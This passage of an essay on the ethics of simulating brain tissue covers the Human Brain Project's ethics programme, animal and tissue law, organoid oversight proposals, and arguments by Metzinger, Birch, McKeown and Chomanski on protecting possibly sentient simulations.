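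Dudai and Evers asked whether people who managed to simulate a brain would understand what they had built. For many scientists, understanding a system means having a mental model that predicts how it would behave under different conditions, and neuroscientists have such models for only a few basic functions of the brain. Dudai and Evers also warned that knowledge of the brain was very limited, that the necessary data would be hard to collect, and that computers were not yet powerful enough.

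Their main argument is that a brain is always partly the result of its owner's experience, so a realistic simulation must represent an "experienced brain". Much of that experience comes from the brain's exchanges with the rest of the body and from the person's life among other people. To include it, modellers would have to simulate real-life situations. Evers called this "a daunting task" in Medical Xpress' *Brain simulation raises questions* (2014), but thought that leaving experience out would severely limit any brain simulation. Segerdahl, who edits the blog of Evers's research centre, adds that the surroundings change the brain constantly, so the two have to keep interacting while the simulation runs.

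The argument would need qualifying if modellers could copy a living person's individual state, because the simulation would start with that person's experience and nobody would have to simulate their childhood. Body and society would matter only after the simulation began.

But Markram planned to generate most of the wiring from the general rules that guide a brain's growth in the womb, rather than copy a person. He also intended to start the model at any age he liked, skipping the years of development. Rules of growth can't supply what a thirty-year-old has learned, so the argument works well against this plan. Markram accepted part of the argument, since he wanted a virtual body and environment for his litmus test, but he meant to add them after building the brain.

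Whether cortex alone could be simulated accurately depends on what the simulation is supposed to match. A slice of cortex in a dish has no body or social life, so a model can match the slice's activity without either, as in Blue Brain's calcium experiment. Experience may still matter somewhat even there, because Barros Zulaica and colleagues found that measured wiring fits a pattern that learning would produce. Dudai and Evers are probably right about cortex as it works in a living person. A model without a body or surroundings might reproduce that cortex's activity for a moment, but it would soon diverge from the original because it would receive the wrong input.

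This is a further difficulty in converting a rodent model into a human one. Even if a simulated rat cortex had learned everything a real one learns, much of that learning would be about whiskers and smells, and replacing the cells with human ones wouldn't turn it into knowledge of language.

Dudai and Evers took no side on whether a computer could be conscious, saying that it depends on whether consciousness requires living matter or only the right organisation. But a simulation that met their standard would have a body, a past and relationships, so its claim to protection would grow stronger as it became more realistic. The head of the ethics programme had therefore given a good reason to write rules for such a simulation before anyone built one.

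### How well the programme did, and what remains of it

Much of the praise for the programme comes from people who worked in it. Stahl and colleagues believe it spread ethical expertise through a project with 116 partners in 19 countries, but admit that nobody can know how the project would have developed without it. They also acknowledge that the programme cost money that could have gone to science, that some researchers saw ethics as an obstacle, and that junior scientists could hardly speak as equals with senior colleagues and officials.

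On balance, the programme deserves credit for dealing with the problems the project actually had. In 2017, patients whose records went into a database could have come to harm, while no simulated human brain yet existed. The programme's narrower failure was that it proposed no warning signs and named nobody to act on them, although members had identified the right questions about simulated minds by 2019. A fourth Opinion could have done at least that much with little effort.

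In the project's last phase, from 2020 to 2023, its managers replaced the separate ethics division with a smaller unit for responsible research and placed philosophers and data specialists in the scientific teams. Evers and her colleague Lise Bitsch call this "a sign of success" in the project's catalogue of its ethics work, Human Brain Project (2023). The change may well have brought ethicists closer to the modellers, but it also left them with less independent influence.

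The project left behind online training courses, a toolkit for responsible brain research, and a collection of essays in which the ethicists look back on their work. Its scientific successor, the EBRAINS platform, now distributes the Jülich group's models and has adopted an ethics policy that builds on the programme's work and centres on human rights. The policy covers the people whose data go into a model, but it is unclear whether it would cover a simulated person.

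## Rules and proposals for limiting work on human brain tissue

Like the EBRAINS policy, the law protects people and not models. A team that wanted to simulate human cortex might need permission to collect tissue and scans, but it wouldn't need it to run the model.

### Animals, patients and their data

The main European law on animal experiments is the EU's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), which is still in force in a 2019 version. Its opening chapter limits it to live vertebrates other than humans and live cephalopods, such as octopuses. Mammal fetuses are covered from the last third of their normal development. Protection ends when researchers kill the animal, rehome it or return it to a suitable habitat. An EU laboratory that wanted rat cortex for a model like Blue Brain's would therefore have duties under the directive until the rat was dead. The directive would not cover the brain slices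 or the model.

The directive also covers experiments in which an anaesthetic keeps the animal from feeling anything. Whether it applies depends on the kind of body involved, so legislators would have to amend it to cover a simulated rat, even if there were good evidence that the rat was in pain.

If anything, animal law encourages simulation. British researchers must follow the 3Rs, which are to replace animals with other methods, reduce the number used, and refine procedures so that the animals suffer less. *Neural organoids*, a May 2026 report by Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, notes that the government also has a strategy for replacing animals in science. An accurate simulated mouse would count as a replacement.

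Rules about human subjects have a similar gap. The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) oversees research on lab-grown brain tissue only if it involves people or their tissue. The Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent for using donated cells in research, but excludes material that researchers create outside the body. The Act applies even less to a file that records the shape of a patient's neuron, because the file contains no cells. Ethics boards do have power over data collection. Stanford's digital brain team, for example, had to wait for a board's approval before it could recruit participants.

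The philosopher John Basl, quoted by Chomanski, pointed out in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness has no oversight designed to protect its subjects. The people closest to the work have mostly left this problem to others. Zanichelli and colleagues excluded ethics, social questions and consciousness from their 2025 survey of brain emulation, which is reasonable for a technical report, but the European ethics programme hadn't written rules for simulations either.

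### Brain tissue grown in a dish

The rules for living human brain tissue outside a body are somewhat more developed. A brain organoid is a small piece of neural tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, which can turn into many other cell types. The largest contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). Organoids stop growing at a few millimetres because they have no blood vessels to carry oxygen to the middle. Most resemble a fetal brain a few months after conception, though researchers have kept some alive for five years. Researchers can also join several organoids into an "assembloid", or transplant them into animals' brains, where they receive blood and sensory input.

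The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes one of the most comprehensive sets of guidelines, though they aren't law. Its *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) puts organoids in Category 1A, which is exempt from specialised ethical review, because the society finds no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. It adds that researchers should watch for ethical problems as organoids mature or are combined.

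The ISSCR last updated its guidelines in August 2025, changing only the parts about embryo models (ISSCR, 2025). The text on organoids dates from 2021. The society is much stricter about embryo models, which are structures that imitate an early human embryo. A specialised committee must approve each project. It asks why a simpler model wouldn't do and sets a time limit for the culture, which can never be open-ended. Researchers must also report back regularly. An animal research committee with added expertise in stem cells or development must review any transplant of human neurons into an animal's brain. Researchers should begin with small pilot studies, and the committee can order them to withdraw animals from the experiment.

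No such conditions apply to an organoid that stays in its dish, however large or old it is. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, said in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that organoids are neither human subjects nor animals, so no regulator looks at "the organoids as organoids". He helped organise the November 2025 Asilomar meeting in California, where scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates discussed the problem. Participants complained that university committees judge one proposal at a time and can't follow the whole field, and that the ISSCR had substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years.

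Some participants wanted "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would make ethical review mandatory. Others suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that seem to be sentient (able to feel), or tracking sustained rhythms and responses to stimuli. The participants didn't choose any thresholds or decide who should enforce them. They agreed that someone should monitor the field continuously, and the 2025 Asilomar Conference (2026) asked in a separate summary for funding committed over five to ten years. Patient advocates said they didn't want research to slow down, but wanted confidence that someone was overseeing it.

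The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reached a similar position six months later. It found that no British law or regulator covers organoids themselves, but thought new legislation would be premature because organoids are still far too simple to suggest that they are sentient. It recommended best-practice guidance instead, along with records of organoid work at every research institution. In July 2026 the British Neuroscience Association reported that participants at a meeting had agreed to form an alliance to write the guidance (BNA, 2026).

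Other countries' rules also focus on where the cells come from. German law allows research on embryonic stem cells only with imported lines that date from before May 2007, but it doesn't put the same limits on stem cells made from adult tissue. In the United States, some restrictions apply only to federally funded research. China issued national ethical guidelines for high-risk stem cell research in 2025, according to a review by Long and Han.

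### Whether to treat a simulation like an organoid

People who worry about organoids because they resemble brains have good reason to worry about low-abstraction models too. Blue Brain's larger model has the layers and cell types of a young rat's cortex, while most organoids are closer to a fetal brain. Compared with the largest organoids, it has at least twice as many neurons, and the simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku has more than four times as many. Simulations also aren't limited in size by a lack of oxygen, as organoids are. If regulators set a trigger by size alone, these models would reach it before any organoid did. Sandberg's rule of assuming that a model has the mental properties of the original would also support treating models and organoids equally.

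The best reason to treat organoids differently from simulations is that organoids consist of living cells, so they might be conscious even if no ordinary computer can be. Chomanski likewise notes that Eric Mandelbaum's objections to conscious emulations may not apply to organoids.

One way to take both arguments into account is to let *q* be the probability that a certain organisation of neurons can suffer when it exists in living tissue. Let *s* be the probability that an ordinary computer running the same organisation could suffer too, if the tissue could. Then

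$$p_{\text{organoid}} = q \qquad\qquad p_{\text{simulation}} = s\,q$$

Someone who thinks *s* is a quarter should be willing to spend a quarter as much on protecting the simulation, if the possible harm is the same. This justifies protecting simulations less, but not ignoring them unless *s* is zero. The formula compares only systems with the same organisation. A real organoid has an additional claim to protection because its cells grow their own connections, while CerebroSim and the Fugaku model can't change theirs.

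Applying the same rules to simulations as to organoids would require almost nothing today, since the ISSCR exempts organoids from special review. It would matter more if the proposed triggers were adopted, though some would need changing for simulations. Sustained rhythms, for instance, are weak evidence of anything in a model whose rhythm depends on its calcium setting.

The Nuffield Council's warning signs are easier to transfer to simulations. They include complexity comparable to that of a human or a protected animal, a connection to an outside environment, and experiments meant to reproduce responses to pain. Markram's 2012 plan would probably have qualified for extra review on these grounds because it included a virtual body and a simulated brain deliberately given a disease, while Blue Brain's isolated block would not have.

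### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. This would stop risky work before anyone had to judge individual models. His main fear is an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a huge and sudden increase in conscious suffering. Because software is easy to copy, one mistake could produce many suffering systems. He would revise the ban as knowledge improved, possibly lifting it early or extending it.

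Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that feel bad to it, and can't recognise its self-model as a model, so that it can't distance itself from the pain. On this account, researchers could prevent suffering by making sure that one of these conditions fails. A small block of touch cortex very probably has no model of itself, so it would be a strange first target for the ban.

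The word "knowingly" makes the moratorium hard to apply. If a team gave the Fugaku model a body and the ability to learn, a functionalist on the team might believe they were risking artificial consciousness, while a colleague who accepted integrated information theory would be sure they weren't. A workable ban would have to list features of the model instead of relying on its builders' beliefs.

The main objection to such limits is that they would hold back research that is already showing some benefits. Researchers used assembloids to study Timothy syndrome, a serious genetic disorder, and saw that neurons weren't migrating normally. They then found a drug that restored normal migration in the assembloids, and it is now being tested for safety in animals. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, argues that work like this should continue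 even though it will probably produce assembloids that can suffer at some point. Researchers can't learn which tissue is conscious without risking creating conscious tissue, and they may have to put tissue under stress to find treatments for certain disorders.

McKeown compares organoid research with animal experiments, which most societies accept because they benefit human health. He admits that his view puts human welfare first and could be called speciesist, meaning unjustifiably biased towards one's own species. But committees overseeing animal research can end an experiment when an animal is in distress, whereas McKeown wouldn't require researchers to stop if an organoid became conscious. The comparison therefore supports stricter limits on research than he proposes.

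His argument is also weaker for detailed cortex simulations, because their results so far are mostly about how tissue behaves, not how to treat disease. A good human model might still help with epilepsy or depression. A ban until 2050 would delay any such benefits, but it's hard to say how large they would be.

A moratorium could also cost animals. Suppose that *M* runs of a simulated mouse would replace *N* experiments on live mice. Suppose too that each run has probability *p* of causing as much suffering as a live experiment, and otherwise causes none. The simulation then reduces expected suffering if

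$$p\,M < N$$

If each run replaces one experiment, this is true for any *p* below 1, so banning the simulation would make things worse. It is no longer true if cheap computing leads people to run the simulation far more often than they would have experimented on mice. Metzinger fears this explosion, although detailed simulations are still too slow to make it an immediate danger. The saving is also uncertain because no detailed cortex model is yet accurate enough to replace animals in general. With organoids, for example, some people expect transplant experiments to increase the demand for laboratory animals.

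### Birch and proportionate precautions

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes that people who deal with a "sentience candidate" should take precautions in proportion to the risk, without waiting for proof that it is sentient. A sentience candidate is a being or system with a realistic possibility of sentience. The evidence for that possibility must be strong enough that ignoring it would be irresponsible, and good enough to show what might harm the candidate and what would protect it.

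Birch and colleagues used a similar approach in 2021 to review the evidence on crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives. They checked eight criteria, some about the nervous system and others about behaviour. Their work influenced the British government's decision to recognise these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Also in 2021, Birch and Heather Browning suggested bringing organoids under the laws on animal research.

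In Britain, following the rules for animal research would require separate licences for the institution, the researcher and the project, plus a review by an animal welfare committee. Applying such rules to simulated cortex would hinder medical research much less than a moratorium, because animal law permits some harmful experiments when the expected benefits are large enough. But if a simulated mouse required as much paperwork as a live one, laboratories would have less reason to switch to simulations, and more experiments on live mice might continue. Simulations would need a quicker procedure to avoid this.

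Deciding which simulations are candidates is harder. The criteria for crabs don't transfer well, because a simulation that copies a brain structure automatically meets any criterion that requires that structure, and a cortex without a body can't show any of the required behaviour. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu's suggestion to regulate organoids by the stage of fetal development they resemble doesn't help either, because Blue Brain's block represents two-week-old tissue throughout the simulation.

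Even so, Birch's framework suits the present situation best, because the duty can start small. Keeping a public record of which models exist, whether they learn and whether they have bodies would take little effort, and regulators could use it if the risk grew.

### Chomanski's doubts about regulators

Chomanski wants institutions to protect any emulation that can have experiences from the people who control it. He doubts that an obvious system of licensing the makers, monitoring them and punishing those who abuse their power would work well, because the officials would be as fallible and self-interested as the scientists.

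His evidence comes from existing institutions meant to protect vulnerable beings. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. Researchers have no good measure of how well ethics boards protect people in studies. The American Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He doubts that voters would know or care enough about emulations to correct a bad regulator, though in theory they could.

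He proposes instead that agencies and governments compete to protect human emulations. An emulation that could work would earn money and pay an agency to protect it, and it could switch to another if the agency did a bad job. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes by treating them well. Agencies would have a financial reason to look for secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring electricity use, since every neglected emulation would be a possible customer.

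The scheme protects only emulations that can earn a living, judge how an agency treats them and sign contracts. An emulation too confused or too slow to work couldn't pay for protection, though it would need it more than the others. A generic human cortex that can't speak would be in that position from the start, and it would also run far too slowly for any employer to hire it.

Because simulated animals can't make contracts, Chomanski would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He accepts that this gives those people a reason to hope for abuse, and suggests that insurers might guard against this by supervising the simulations' makers. The same scheme could cover a human cortex that can't speak, but a court would still need proof of harm, which nobody can yet provide for any simulation.

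Chomanski rejects an outright ban because it would give up the benefits of emulation and might create a black market. His proposals would therefore hinder medicine less than Metzinger's and let researchers use simulated animals in place of live ones, but protection would mostly come after somebody had been hurt.

### A separate worry about AI

Some people oppose emulation research because partial success could speed up dangerous AI, a concern separate from suffering. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, researchers would probably understand parts of how the brain learns. AI developers could then use that knowledge to build systems with human-like abilities but without human values. *Whole brain emulation*, a page by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, likewise warns that emulation technology could help people develop less safe kinds of AI. One reply, in *Will whole brain emulation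 matter for the AI transition*, is that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. This addresses the fear of emulations themselves better than the fear that developers will borrow ideas from them. But the worry hardly applies to Blue Brain's 2015 block or the Fugaku model, because neither can learn and so neither contains a learning method to borrow.

### What holds the work back

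Simulation of a generic piece of human cortex is limited almost entirely by a lack of data and computing power, which also led Blue Brain to start with rodents. A group could download existing tracings of human neurons, guess the missing channel data and wiring, and run the simulation on a large computer without breaking any of the rules on animals, donors or stem cells.

Rules matter much more for copying a particular person, because they are one cause of the data shortage. No ethics board would let researchers record from a person and then kill them to map the wiring, as they do with mice, or alter genes throughout a healthy person's brain. A donor could agree to a scan after a natural death, but modellers would still lack the recordings they want. Rules written to protect living people therefore also delay the kind of simulation most likely to be a person.

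The need for computing power is a less dependable restraint, because computers keep improving. For now, a detailed simulation of the human neocortex would need supercomputers, which makes the work easy to find. Supercomputer centres could ask applicants for computing time whether a model learns, has a body or is meant to reproduce pain. Participants at Asilomar suggested that journals make authors certify that organoid work has had ethical review, and journals could ask the same of modellers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a few funders, journals and computing centres could set rules that reached most of them.
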